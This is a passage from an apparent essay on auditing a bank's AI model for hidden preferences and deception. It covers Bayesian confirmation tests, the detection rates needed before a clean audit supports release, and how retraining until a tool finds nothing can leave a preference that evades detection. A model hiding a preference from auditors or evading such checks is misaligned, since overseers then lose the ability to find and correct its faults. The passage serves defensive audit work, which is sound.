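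That probability is too low to announce that the model is biased, but high enough to justify an experiment. The auditor adds or removes mentions of golf clubs in otherwise identical letters. If this test confirms 90% of real preferences and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, a positive result raises the probability that the preference is real to about 79%. This assumes that the two methods make their mistakes independently. Changing the letters or searching the training data is less likely to repeat the first method's mistake than getting a second description of the same activations.

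A confirmed finding supports claims only about the version of the model and the kinds of input that were tested. It can justify a repair, a restriction or a delay even if the tool misses most other faults, because one serious fault is reason enough for the bank not to release the model. The finding doesn't show that this fault was the model's main problem, and the bank can't claim that the repair worked until it has tested the repaired version.

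A clean result supports a much narrower claim. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a hidden preference at 10% before the audit and will release the model only if a clean result lowers it below 2%. With no false alarms, the audit would need to detect at least 82% of such preferences. To be 95% confident of that, the bank would have to plant the preference in 16 separate copies of the model and catch it in every one. The release argument should therefore name the fault, the tool and the measured detection rate, because "We found no signs of deception" is a poor summary if nobody has measured how often the tool finds deception.

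Amodei's cycle of scanning, treating and scanning again can also make the second scan less reliable. If the bank keeps retraining the model until the tool finds nothing, the model may end up with a preference that the tool can't detect. To guard against this, the auditor can reserve another tool and a set of letters that nobody uses during the repairs, then use both once to test the version that the bank intends to release.
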